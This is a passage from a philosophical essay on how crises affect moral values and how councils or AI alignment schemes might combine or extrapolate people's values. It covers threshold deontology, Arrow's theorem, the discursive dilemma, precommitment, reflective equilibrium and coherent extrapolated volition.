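Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, objects that Walzer applies the idea of supreme emergency only to killing innocent people on purpose. Neu argues that a commander already faces a supreme emergency when he has moral reasons for an attack that he knows will kill innocent people, even if he doesn't intend their deaths. Such decisions are common in war. If Neu is right, supreme emergencies are much less rare than Walzer supposed, and the morality of emergencies is harder to separate from the morality of ordinary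 fighting.

### Where to put the threshold

Walzer's exception resembles a more general view called threshold deontology. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. Threshold deontologists agree, but only up to a point. In the legal philosopher Michael Moore's version, as described in *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000), you may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but you may, and perhaps must, if it would save enough people.

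The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* distinguishes a fixed threshold for justifying a wrong from a sliding one, which is higher for more serious wrongs, so stepping on a snail takes less to justify than stepping on a baby. The same idea can apply to a person's freedom to put her own life first, so a crisis can demand more of people as well as allow them more. A man may normally spend Saturday in his garden, but if the river is about to flood the town, he may have to fill sandbags.

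Many critics object that any threshold is arbitrary. The philosopher Anthony Ellis makes the case in detail in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*. He imagines terrorists who threaten to kill hostages unless you murder one innocent person. In Act 1, the murder saves one hostage, in Act 2 two, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so the murder must become right at some number. But Ellis argues that nobody can give a reason for choosing that number over the next one, and that the difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

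Ellis thinks the problem arises because deontologists treat murder as wrong in itself and then try to weigh that wrongness against consequences. He contrasts this with speed limits. People disagree about when a driver may speed to get a heart attack patient to hospital, but they know how to argue about it because the limit and the exception both serve to protect life. He sees no common measure like this for weighing the wrongness of murder against consequences.

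He considers several replies:

- A wise person can judge each case without a formula. Ellis answers that she still needs something to base her judgment on, and that this is exactly what is missing.
- There is a correct number, but we don't know it. Ellis finds it hard to imagine what more anyone could learn about saving 27 people that would reveal it.
- The boundary is vague, as with baldness, where no particular hair makes the difference. Ellis replies that someone still has to explain why the vague region is around 50 and not around 10.

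His own solution is to treat moral rules more like laws. Lawmakers with a clear aim can find a reasonable range and choose a point within it, and nobody minds that the exact point is arbitrary. This is sensible, but it gives up the idea that murder is wrong in itself, which attracts many people to deontology.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends another reply for a different threshold, the amount of some quality a being must have before it matters morally. The reply is that crossing the threshold makes a moderate difference rather than a radical one. Similarly, if killing one person to save 49 were slightly wrong and killing one to save 51 were slightly right, the lack of a reason for choosing 50 would be less troubling. But this doesn't suit anyone who thinks killing one to save 49 is still terribly wrong.

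The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Alexander with raising a stranger problem for thresholds. Suppose murder becomes permissible when it would save 50 people, and there are 49 hostages. You could put one more person in danger to reach the threshold, then commit the murder and save all 50. According to Hurd (*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, 2018), Alexander's basic worry is that thresholds are foreign to deontology and that its defenders add them only to escape counterexamples.

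These objections matter less for deciding whether a crisis has changed someone's values. A woman's threshold could be arbitrary and still stay the same for forty years. If it is 50, she will refuse to kill in almost every situation and agree to in one terrible one, without her values changing. To show that they had changed, we would need evidence that her threshold had moved, say from 50 to 20.

The sliding threshold may also be much the same as a trade-off weight. Suppose she counts a death she causes as 50 times as bad as a death she fails to prevent. She would then refuse to kill one person to save 49, but would kill one to save 51. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a sliding threshold may give the same verdicts as a theory that weights harms like this, in which case her choices couldn't show which she believed.

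Many people may have no exact threshold. Landy and colleagues' reversals suggest that when a threshold seems to move during a crisis, the only change may be in how people were asked about it.

### Excuses and justifications

Hume, Walzer and the threshold deontologists all believe that an emergency can justify an otherwise wrong act, making it right in the circumstances. On the opposing view, an emergency can only excuse the act, which means that it was still wrong but the person doesn't deserve the usual blame, perhaps because hardly anyone could have resisted the same fear. If a terrified man pulls a woman out of a lifeboat to take her seat, most people might forgive him, but his fear didn't weaken her right to the seat.

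The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a bolder version of this view, in which someone who tortures an innocent person to save a thousand others does wrong but deserves praise for it. It objects that condemning an act while praising the person who did it makes for an odd morality, and asks whether someone facing this choice should avoid the wrong or seek the praise. A simple excuse avoids both problems, because it offers no praise and it is still clear that the man should leave the woman in her seat.

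However, the excuse view also needs a threshold. A man who pushes because he will otherwise almost certainly drown has a better excuse than one who fears getting wet. The threshold matters less here than it does for right and wrong, because blame comes in degrees. As Ellis points out, courts can hold that murder is always illegal and still accept pleas of mitigation.

The philosopher Bernard Williams took a third position, that the most horrifying choices are beyond morality and that in such cases we just act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an unhappy view, since we could then no longer rely on morality and reason when things became difficult. Williams's view also leaves survivors with nothing to say to the people they harmed, who may reasonably want to know whether they were wronged.

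An apology doesn't show whether an act was justified, because someone who sets aside a duty for a more important one may still owe something. If the grocer takes a neighbour's boat without permission so that she can rescue her children, she can be right to take it and still owe him an apology and the cost of repainting the boat.

Having stable values doesn't excuse what someone does in a crisis either. Suppose that in another fire, the woman from the bakery gains 10 by pushing ahead and the others lose 15. If she gives their losses a weight of 0.5, pushing is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 to her, so she pushes. Someone who cared about everybody equally would get 10 − 15 = −5 and wait. The fire has shown how little she values other people, without changing her values.

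Neither view covers every case. A drowning man who grabs a floating plank that belongs to somebody else seems to do nothing wrong, so Hume seems right about this case. But the crew members who reportedly took the Principessa Mafalda's first lifeboat have at best an excuse for leaving, and a weaker excuse for not going back.

Some cases fall between these, and even people with firm principles disagree about them. If everyone in a lifeboat will starve unless they kill and eat one of the group, some deontologists allow the killing because the victim would have died anyway, while others forbid it because it uses him as a means.

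### When conduct changes values

So far, the stakes and the weights have been separate explanations, but one can lead to the other. In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin see values as part of how people adapt to their surroundings. Values are stable by default because people rarely think about them and tend to forget or reinterpret whatever doesn't fit them. They can change through repeated reminders, or through deliberate thought when something makes people question what they care about.

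One cause they discuss is a person's own behaviour. Someone who keeps acting in a new way may conclude from her behaviour that she values it, or may start to defend it as something she values. In the first week of a siege, the woman from the bakery may push to the front because her children are hungry, though her weight on others is still 0.5. After a year, she may have decided that people have to look after themselves, and her weight may have fallen to 0.2. If so, she will keep pushing to the front after the siege ends.

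The same process could make people kinder. A man who spends three months ferrying strangers out of a flooded valley may come to care more about strangers. Bardi and Goodwin expect this kind of change to be weaker in collectivist cultures, where psychologists have found less consistency between people's behaviour and their inner attributes. They based their theory mainly on laboratory experiments and on changes such as moving country or starting a job, so applying it to sieges and floods is a reasonable guess.

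Some evidence suggests that changes in daily life have a considerable effect on people's values. *The Dual Route to Value Change* describes a two-year study of Australian adults in which those who had gone through more life-changing events also changed their values more. In *The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009), age had only a marginal effect on value change after accounting for such events. A family that loses its home and work in a flood should therefore change its values more than one that watches the flood on television.

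People disagree about whether crises change values partly because they define a change in values differently. Bardi and Goodwin count any change in a person's ratings, even if it lasts only as long as an experiment. They cite a study of Chinese participants fluent in English, in which those who answered a values questionnaire in English gave more priority to individualistic values than those who answered in Chinese. By this definition, crises obviously change values, but so does something as minor as the language of a questionnaire.

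They also suggest thinking of each person's values as varying around a personal average, more widely for some people than for others. A crisis could push someone to the edge of their usual range for a month, or it could move the average itself. Only a shift in the average would be a lasting change, and a single survey taken during the crisis can't show which of the two happened.

### Strong situations and weak character

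People can also act more alike in a crisis while their values differ as much as before. Psychologists, following Walter Mischel, call a situation strong when it gives nearly everyone the same idea of what to do and a good reason to do it. Cautious and daring drivers both stop at a red light, and they behave differently only when the light is yellow. The burning building in the queue model is a strong situation, like the red light, because everyone with a weight below 1 does the same thing.

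If disasters are strong situations, the values people reported beforehand should predict their conduct less well than usual. That wouldn't mean their values had changed. But not all disasters are strong situations. Workplace psychologists consider a situation stronger when instructions are clear and consistent, people have little freedom to act, and their actions have serious consequences. What passengers do on a sinking ship has serious consequences, but they may have no instructions. In a smoke-filled corridor where nobody knows the way out, a person's values might matter more than they do in an ordinary queue.

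The American philosopher John Doris went further in *Lack of Character* (2002), arguing that experiments like the one on the hurried seminarians count against the belief that people have broad traits, such as compassion, that show in very different situations. In his view, people have at most narrow traits, so a man may be reliably generous with his friends but ungenerous with his colleagues. If Doris is right, people probably lack general compassion even before a crisis, so the crisis doesn't destroy it.

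One reply is that a single action is a poor measure of character, just as a single question is a poor measure of values. The seminarians each passed the groaning man only once. If the researchers had watched each seminarian pass fifty people in need over a year, some might have stopped far more often than others, even if being late made all of them less likely to stop. The seminarians' own accounts are also consistent with stable compassion, since a person can fail to notice that someone needs help, or put another obligation first, without caring any less.

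These replies defend a person's character only on average, so they offer little reassurance to somebody who needs help on a particular day. Doris's idea of narrow traits also fits the finding that adolescents' values at home, at school and as citizens were only loosely related. If he is right, what the grocer did in the last flood predicts what she will do in the next one better than how she runs her shop in a dry year.

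## Combining the values of many people

A town council planning for the next flood wants a policy that fits what thousands of residents value. But the residents disagree with one another, and many will give different answers about what they value during the flood than they do in a dry year. Aggregation combines many people's answers into a single ranking or decision.

The political theorist Christian List, in *Social Choice Theory*, gives votes, preferences, judgments and welfare as examples of inputs to collective decision procedures. None of these is quite a value in the sense of an abstract goal. A preference ranks particular options, such as rationing water equally over serving whoever comes first. A judgment accepts or rejects a statement, such as "the river will reach the market square". A resident's preferences and judgments depend partly on her values, but also on her beliefs about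 the river. A procedure that takes preferences as input will therefore respond to news as well as to changes in values.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three residents rank three ways of sharing out water in a flood.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Equal rations | Children first | First come, first served |
| Omar | Children first | First come, first served | Equal rations |
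| Lena | First come, first served | Equal rations | Children first |

Ruth and Lena prefer equal rations over children first. Ruth and Omar prefer children first over first come, first served. But Omar and Lena prefer first come, first served over equal rations, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the council votes on two policies and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes determines the result.

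The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering this problem in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that it isn't peculiar to majority voting. He set five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- It works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
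- If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts that option higher. This is the weak Pareto principle.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Some people, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others would give up one of the conditions or collect more information than rankings. Arrow used only rankings because he saw no meaningful way to add up how strongly different people want things. If a flood made every resident want equal rations twice as badly but left all their rankings the same, a procedure that uses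 only rankings would give the same result as before.

Ruth, Omar and Lena each have perfectly consistent rankings, and problems arise only when the council combines them. Arrow assumed that every person's ranking is complete, meaning that she prefers one of any two options or finds them equally good, and transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Real people's rankings often don't meet these conditions, which causes problems for the procedure even before anyone combines them.

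Lena may be unable to say whether children first is better than equal rations, which is different from finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, adding a litre to everyone's share under equal rations would make her prefer that policy, but if she can't compare them, she may still be unable to say which is better. If the council recorded a tie, it would be attributing to her a judgment she hasn't made.

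Omar may have a complete ranking that changes with how the question is asked. Landy and colleagues' participants favoured different actions when they filled in a number than when they chose directly. If Omar is like them, he has two rankings and the council has to pick one, so a clerk who designs the form could decide the policy without meaning to.

Ruth's ranking may change when the water rises. Arrow's framework requires a procedure to give a result for every combination of rankings that people could have, so the procedure will produce one collective ranking from the answers in May and another from the answers in the flood. However, the framework has no rule for which one the council should follow.

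Arrow's independence condition limits how the two results can differ. If the flood puts residents off first come, first served, but each of them still ranks the other two policies, equal rations and children first, in the same order as before, then the collective order of those two must also stay the same. The economist Ian Little objected that when tastes change we get "a new world and a new order", which needn't correspond to the old order in any particular way. Arrow's condition seems more sensible for a town in a flood, since it would be strange for the council to switch from equal rations to children first only because residents had turned against first come, first served.

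### The discursive dilemma

Combining judgments causes a similar problem. It is especially relevant in emergencies, because the decision to suspend a liberty usually depends on both a fact and a value. Suppose the three residents are deciding whether to impose a night curfew.

| | The threat is grave | A grave threat justifies suspending this liberty | Suspend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
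| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent. Omar thinks the danger is real but doesn't think it justifies a curfew, while Lena would accept a curfew in a grave emergency but doesn't believe this is one. Yet a majority accepts each reason for a curfew, and a majority rejects the curfew itself. This inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, insists on distinguishing it from the doctrinal paradox, a closely related problem that legal scholars had found in courts with several judges.

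Now suppose an engineer convinces Lena that the threat is grave. She changes her first answer to yes and, to stay consistent, her last answer too. A majority now supports suspending the liberty, though nobody's values have changed. A newspaper that had polled people only about the curfew would probably report that the town had turned against freedom. Surveys of support for civil liberties can mislead in the same way unless they also measure how serious people think the danger is.

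List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* compares two ways of deciding such cases. The council can vote only on the curfew and leave people's reasons private, or it can vote on each reason and work out the answer from the results. Before Lena spoke to the engineer, a vote on the curfew would have let people go out, while a vote on the reasons would have kept them at home, even though only Ruth wanted that.

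Voting only on the curfew lets people who agree about what to do disagree about why. But voting on the reasons leaves a record of them, which is useful in an emergency. If the record shows that the council imposed the curfew because a majority thought the threat was grave, residents can more easily demand an end to it once the threat has passed.

The two methods can easily disagree in a large town. Suppose 60% of residents think the threat is grave, 60% think a grave threat would justify a curfew, and the two opinions are unrelated. Then only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, accept both and support the curfew. If bad news raises the share who think the threat is grave to 90%, support for the curfew rises to 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, a narrow majority, even though the share who think a grave threat would justify it is still 60%.

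List also calculated how often the methods would disagree if every possible combination of judgments on two reasons and a conclusion were equally likely. For large groups the figure approaches 25%, compared with under 9% for a voting cycle among three candidates. These figures suggest that the dilemma could matter in practice, but they don't predict how often councils will face it, because real opinions aren't spread so evenly.

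List shows that when the statements are logically connected like these, no voting procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, follow the majority on every statement and always reach a consistent result. A council can avoid the contradiction by deciding fewer questions, by ignoring the majority on some of them, or by having people talk until their judgments line up better. A town may not have time for such talks when the river is rising.

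### Following the calm answer or the average

Suppose residents vote in May on how long a curfew the council may impose, and most would accept no curfew. In November, during an epidemic, the same people would accept ten days. The council could handle this difference in at least four ways.

The council could follow the vote from May. That would protect residents if their answers in November came from panic or a false rumour. But people in May may not have known what they were voting on. The students in Van Boven and colleagues' study overestimated, while calm, how brave they would be five days later. A resident who has never lived through an epidemic may likewise underestimate how much she will want her neighbours to stay indoors. The council would also ignore anything people had learned since May, including whether curfews work.

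If we count each resident's calm self in May and frightened self in November as separate voters, a council that always follows the May selves makes them dictators, in Arrow's terms, over the November selves. That may be acceptable, since they are the same people, but the council needs a better reason than calmness alone, because calm people can still be ignorant and the residents' frightened judgement can be right.

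The council could instead average the two answers, zero and ten days, which gives a five-day curfew that nobody wanted at either time. Five days is too many in an ordinary month, and if an infected person can pass on the disease for ten days, it is too short to be much use in an epidemic. The average also depends on how often the council polls residents. If it polled them every month for a year and the epidemic lasted one month, the average would be less than a day.

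Averaging works better when a person's answers vary more or less at random, as they seem to in close decisions about who should get a kidney. In the curfew vote, though, the difference between the answers is useful because it shows that residents want different rules for different circumstances.

Averaging helps even less if people rank policies instead of naming a number. Suppose Ruth held her own ranking in spring, Omar's during the flood and Lena's a month later. A majority vote among those three rankings would produce a cycle in which each policy loses to another, so Ruth would have the same problem as the whole town.

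### Tying values to circumstances

The council could also record both answers with the circumstances each applies to, allowing no curfew in an ordinary month and a curfew of up to ten days in an epidemic. This seems the most natural response to conditional values. If residents always thought a curfew was acceptable only in an epidemic, the two votes never conflicted.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed a method of this kind to give AI systems a set of values to follow. They reject averaging because people live in different circumstances, and an average doesn't show which values are useful in which circumstances. They also think people's values improve as they learn, so an average would hold everyone back to the middle.

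They tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex and political affiliation. A chatbot asked each person how an AI system should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It then kept asking what the person paid attention to in such choices until it could write a short description of the value behind the answer.

People then read stories about a character who moved from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising a person in distress, and said whether the character had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. Support passes along the arrows, so if some people think B is wiser than A and others think C is wiser than B, C benefits from both sets of votes.

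A graph like this keeps both the value a person holds when calm and the one they hold when frightened, so no one has to decide which is the real one. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for advice and then starts to panic. Because the context has changed, a different value may apply.

The participants mostly liked the result, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. But they spent a median of only 15 minutes answering online questions about what matters to people in distress. The result is much more detailed than an ordinary poll, but it has the same weakness as a guide to crises, because people gave their answers in calm times.

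One result suggests a partial remedy. In 60 of the conversations, the participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. The value that came up most often in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the ranking as more people voted, even though the researchers gave these women's answers no extra weight. A town could hope that the values of residents who have been through a flood would rise in the same way. However, this is one value on one topic, and it came up in only 22% of the 60 conversations.

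Another result fits less well with the idea that values belong to particular contexts. People picked values that others had described for different questions as wise for their own question just as often (38.3%) as values described for that question (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues welcome this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that context mattered less than they believed. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because each person saw only values that resembled their own.

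The method also has limitations, which its designers acknowledge. An AI model wrote the stories to present each change as a gain in wisdom, which may have swayed the votes. The method cannot resolve cycles, although only one small cycle appeared. It may also do badly in situations where no human has yet become wise, such as an unprecedented crisis.

Nobody can ask everyone about everything, either. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) imagine that each person on earth contributes one item, such as a wish for the future, and that everyone then spends a year doing nothing but rating these items, at ten seconds each. After that year, they would have completed 0.04% of the ratings.

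### When the weights depend on the option

When values are tied to circumstances, the procedure for combining them can also reject an option that everyone prefers. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) shows this with an imaginary firefighting robot in a burning hospital. The robot can save either a room full of insulin, which is scarce because of a blockade, or a room with one unconscious patient.

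The options are scored using two ethical theories. Act utilitarianism judges each action by its consequences. Two-level utilitarianism applies general rules, such as saving lives wherever possible, and considers the consequences only when no rule applies. The starting weights, 0.6 for act utilitarianism and 0.4 for two-level utilitarianism, represent the shares of people who favour each theory.

The robot is bad at predicting consequences in the time it has, so Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's weight by 0.1 whenever its score for a room relies on such predictions. Only the two-level theory's score for the patient's room relies on a rule instead, so that weight is not reduced. Szabo and Modgil then rescale the two theories' weights for each room so that they add up to 1.

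| | Insulin: score | Insulin: weight | Patient: score | Patient: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The insulin scores higher under both theories, but the patient's room has the higher total, so the robot goes there. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which Arrow thought hardly anybody could dispute. The arithmetic would be the same if the two theories were two groups of residents. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can violate the principle in this way.

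They argue that this isn't a flaw and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data reverses in the total. In their example, each department at the University of California, Berkeley admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, because more women applied to the departments that were hardest to get into.

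The comparison seems to count against them. At Berkeley, the total was misleading, and each department's figures were a better guide to how it treated women. By the same reasoning, the robot should accept the conclusion both theories support and save the insulin.

The patient's room wins because its weights have moved towards the theory that gives higher scores. Caution about bad predictions doesn't explain the result either, because the insulin isn't penalised for being uncertain. Both of its scores rely on predictions, so both weights shrink by the same proportion, and rescaling returns them to 0.6 and 0.4.

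If the robot used the same weights for both rooms, it would save the insulin. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the totals are 2.2 and 1.2, and with 0.13 and 0.87, they are 3.61 and 2.61. So a council can avoid the problem by letting the weights depend on the situation but not on the option. It might give engineers' opinions extra weight during a flood, as long as it uses the same weights to score evacuating the town and staying put.

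### Acting only on what holds in both

The most cautious council would act only on what residents want both in May and in November. If both times they want the town to deliver food to anyone too sick to shop, but they change their minds about the curfew, the council would organise the deliveries and take no action on the curfew.

Konya and colleagues recommend something similar for legislatures. Because legislatures pass only a few laws at a time and intend them to last, they should focus on finding wishes that are stable and widely shared. Acting on such wishes is less likely to embarrass a government a year later. Disagreements are also informative, since they show which actions many people would object to.

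The main drawback of this approach is that it gives no guidance on the questions a crisis makes urgent. By doing nothing about the curfew, the cautious council also ends up following the calm vote, because people can still go out at night, which they wanted in May but don't want in November.

A value or belief can also be both stable and terrible. Villagers in Tanzania who believed in witches probably did so in good years as well as bad ones, and that consistency would not have protected an old woman whom they blamed for a drought.

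### Rules made before the emergency

One procedure in international law combines several of these responses. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights sets out in advance which rights a government may limit in an emergency (lawyers call this derogation) and which it may not.

A town could write a charter on the same principle. In an ordinary year, its residents might agree that the council may impose a curfew and close the market during an emergency, but that the police may never beat a prisoner. When an epidemic arrives, the council can use its emergency powers without anyone having to decide whether the residents' values have changed.

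This is a form of precommitment, in which people make it difficult in advance to do something they expect to be tempted to do later. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Precommitment suits people like Loewenstein's thirsty woman, who makes plans while calm and abandons them when thirsty. If residents would agree to beatings when frightened and be ashamed of it a month later, they have good reason to rule out beatings while they are calm.

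However, the charter depends on the residents' foresight. If they leave closing the bridge off the list of emergency powers, and it starts to crack in a flood, the council must either break the charter or let people keep driving across. A vaguer charter would avoid this, but it would also be easier to abuse.

A charter also moves much of the argument from values to facts, because someone has to decide whether there is an emergency. Lena accepted the curfew as soon as she believed the threat was grave. She would have accepted it even if the engineer had been wrong, or if the mayor had sent him to frighten her. A false alarm could therefore take away people's freedom to go out at night, although the charter would still protect prisoners from beatings.

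The comparison with Ulysses is also less exact for a town than for one person. Ulysses chose to be tied up, whereas a majority that writes a charter also binds the people who voted against it and children who will be adults by the next epidemic. The majority may protect the freedoms it uses and let the council suspend those its opponents use. Ulysses also had a crew who couldn't hear the Sirens and kept him tied up when he begged to be released, whereas the officials who enforce the charter in an epidemic may be as frightened as everyone else.

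## Extrapolating from the values people have now

If residents were ignorant or prejudiced when they wrote their town's charter, it will bind the town to their ignorance and prejudice in every later emergency. Some philosophers, and later some artificial intelligence researchers, have proposed extrapolating from people's current values instead, which means working out what people would value if they knew more, reasoned better or had reflected longer.

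Suppose Ruth says in an ordinary year that the police must never torture anyone. Then a bomb kills thirty people at the market, and the police arrest a man who may know where a second bomb is. Ruth is terrified and says they should torture him. A council that only combines opinions has to pick one of her answers or somehow use both. Extrapolating her values means trying to work out what she would think if she understood the case properly.

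### Reflective equilibrium

The political philosopher John Rawls described one way of doing this in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person using it goes through four steps:

1. She collects her considered judgments. These are the ones she makes when she is reasonably well informed, isn't scared or upset, and doesn't stand to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls also let her discard any judgment she had little confidence in.
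2. She looks for principles that would explain these judgments and extend them to new cases.
3. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one of them, after considering the arguments on each side and anything relevant from fields such as psychology.
4. She continues until her principles and judgments agree.

In an ordinary year, Ruth might start by judging that the police may shoot a gunman who is about to fire into a crowd but may not torture a prisoner. She tries the principle that they should do whatever saves the most lives. That would allow shooting the gunman, but it would also let the police torture a prisoner's small daughter to make him talk. Ruth finds that appalling, so she gives up the principle and looks for one that distinguishes attackers from helpless people. If the arguments for saving the most lives had convinced her, she could instead have kept the principle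 and changed her mind about torture.

In a "narrow" equilibrium she would only make the opinions she began with consistent. Rawls preferred a "wide" one, in which she considers every plausible principle and all the arguments for each, though he doubted that anyone could finish doing this. She can revise any of the opinions she started with and may end up with a very different outlook, but what she said after the bomb plays no part because the first step removed it.

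### Advice from a better-informed self

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that making a person's judgments consistent doesn't make them credible, since a good novel is consistent too. Defenders of Rawls reply that judgments which have survived a wide range of arguments are more credible than judgments nobody has examined. The reply seems right, but it doesn't help much with somebody who starts from monstrous convictions and reasons carefully from them.

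According to a review by Norlin (1995), accounts like those of Brandt and another philosopher, Peter Railton, hold that a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood and could fully imagine her situation and the different lives open to her. These accounts are attractive because they connect her good with something that could motivate her, and they exclude desires that depend on a mistake.

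To apply the idea, we start with Ruth's actual character and desires, and suppose that she knows all the relevant facts, pictures them vividly and reasons without error. We then ask what this informed Ruth would want the actual Ruth to do. The informed Ruth's advice can differ from what she would do herself. For example, she doesn't need a map of the town, but she may well advise the actual Ruth to buy one. After the bomb, the informed Ruth would know whether the prisoner knows anything, how often torture produces the truth, what it is like to be tortured and what it is like to lose a child at the market. She would also know that the actual Ruth is terrified, and might tell her to leave the decision to somebody else.

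Michael Smith and Philip Pettit used the same idea to explain what reasons people have for acting. In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert defends a version of it but argues that the adviser is too closely tied to the actual person's psychology to supply reasons unconnected to her motives. If so, a cruel man's adviser may know more than he does but still be cruel.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

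Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a procedure of this kind as the goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. He didn't want its programmers to write a list of moral principles for it instead. People care about hundreds of things, and a system that followed a list of ten would sacrifice whatever wasn't on it, for example by taking away people's liberty to keep them safe. The programmers might also be wrong, and he didn't think they deserved more say than anyone else.

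He begins with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for box A, yet there is a sense in which he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. The AI would work out the volitions of everyone alive by predicting what they would want after four changes:

- **They knew more.** Fred would ask for box B.
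- **They thought faster.** A man with a complicated plan for getting a banana would see the simple one.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is hatred, which he believes can never justify killing and which he hopes to outgrow. With less hatred he would be horrified at the idea, so killing Steve is no part of his volition.
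- **They had grown up farther together.** The AI would also predict how people would influence one another, so as not to model each of them thinking alone in a padded cell.

Three measures describe how well extrapolation works for a given person and question. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated answer is. Muddle is how far the person contradicts himself, as when he wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the answer to him as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find the answer incomprehensible.

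The AI would then look for coherence, which Yudkowsky defines as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with little muddle or spread on the question and no strong disagreement. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He gives no formula, but if each weak preference counted as 0.1 and each strong one as 0.8, then among 100 people the weak side would total 6 and the strong side 8. He also wanted it to be easier to block an agreement than to create one.

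The AI would need more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Spread, muddle and distance should weaken the case for bringing something about faster than the case for preventing something. If people's volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI must not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

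This procedure was only meant to start the process. The AI would first find out what procedure, if any, people would want instead. Before he published the essay, Yudkowsky had also begun to doubt whether the initial design should include the rules about coherence and influence, including the higher bar for "do this". He worried that requiring wide agreement could make a bad first design too hard to replace.

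### Why Ruth changed her mind

Ruth said that the police must never torture anyone, but after the bomb she said they should torture the prisoner. How much spread, muddle or distance there is in her volition depends on why she changed her mind.

She may have heard a false rumour that the prisoner confessed to planting a second bomb. If she would go back to her old view after learning that the police had the wrong man, her case is just like Fred's boxes. There is hardly any muddle or spread, and the distance is short.

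Or perhaps she was thinking of burglars when she answered in the ordinary year, and would have said yes if someone had asked her about torturing a prisoner who could save hundreds of people. In that case, her two answers express one conditional value and don't conflict. Her volition would include torturing a prisoner in that situation, which many people will think is a good reason not to follow it.

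Fear may instead have made her stop caring what happens to the prisoner. Suppose she has always believed that fear doesn't excuse cruelty, and a month later she will be horrified at what she said. Her case then resembles Fred's wish to kill Steve. Torture goes against her volition, but at a medium distance, because nobody could have changed her mind in a few minutes on the day of the bomb.

If Ruth were muddled, she would object whatever the police did. She would be ashamed of the town if they tortured the prisoner, and furious with them for being squeamish if they didn't and a second bomb went off.

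Finally, her volition may be spread. If she spends the next year reflecting and happens to get to know a survivor of torture, she will end up rejecting torture for good, but if she gets to know a mother who lost her son at the market, she will end up accepting it. Either view would be consistent, but nobody can predict which one she will reach.

An AI that had only Ruth's two statements couldn't tell these cases apart, because it wouldn't know what caused the change. The four explanations of why people act differently in a crisis are hard to tell apart for the same reason. Yudkowsky assumed the AI might be able to find the answer in a complete scan of her brain. A town council would have to ask her, correct the rumour and ask again.

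The lower bar for "stop" doesn't rule out torture when Ruth is muddled or undecided, because finding the second bomb would also stop something, namely an explosion. If the AI needs little agreement to prevent either one, the rule doesn't determine which to put first.

### Whether calm judgments deserve more authority

What Ruth said after the bomb doesn't meet Rawls's conditions, because she was scared, stood to gain if the police found the second bomb, and probably knew little about the prisoner.

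We have good reasons to be wary of what people say in that state. According to Loewenstein, fear narrows attention to whatever would relieve it, so a frightened woman will tend to overlook the prisoner and anyone else who isn't in danger with her. Deferring fully to her judgment would also reward people for frightening her. A government that wanted permission to torture could get it by exaggerating the threat.

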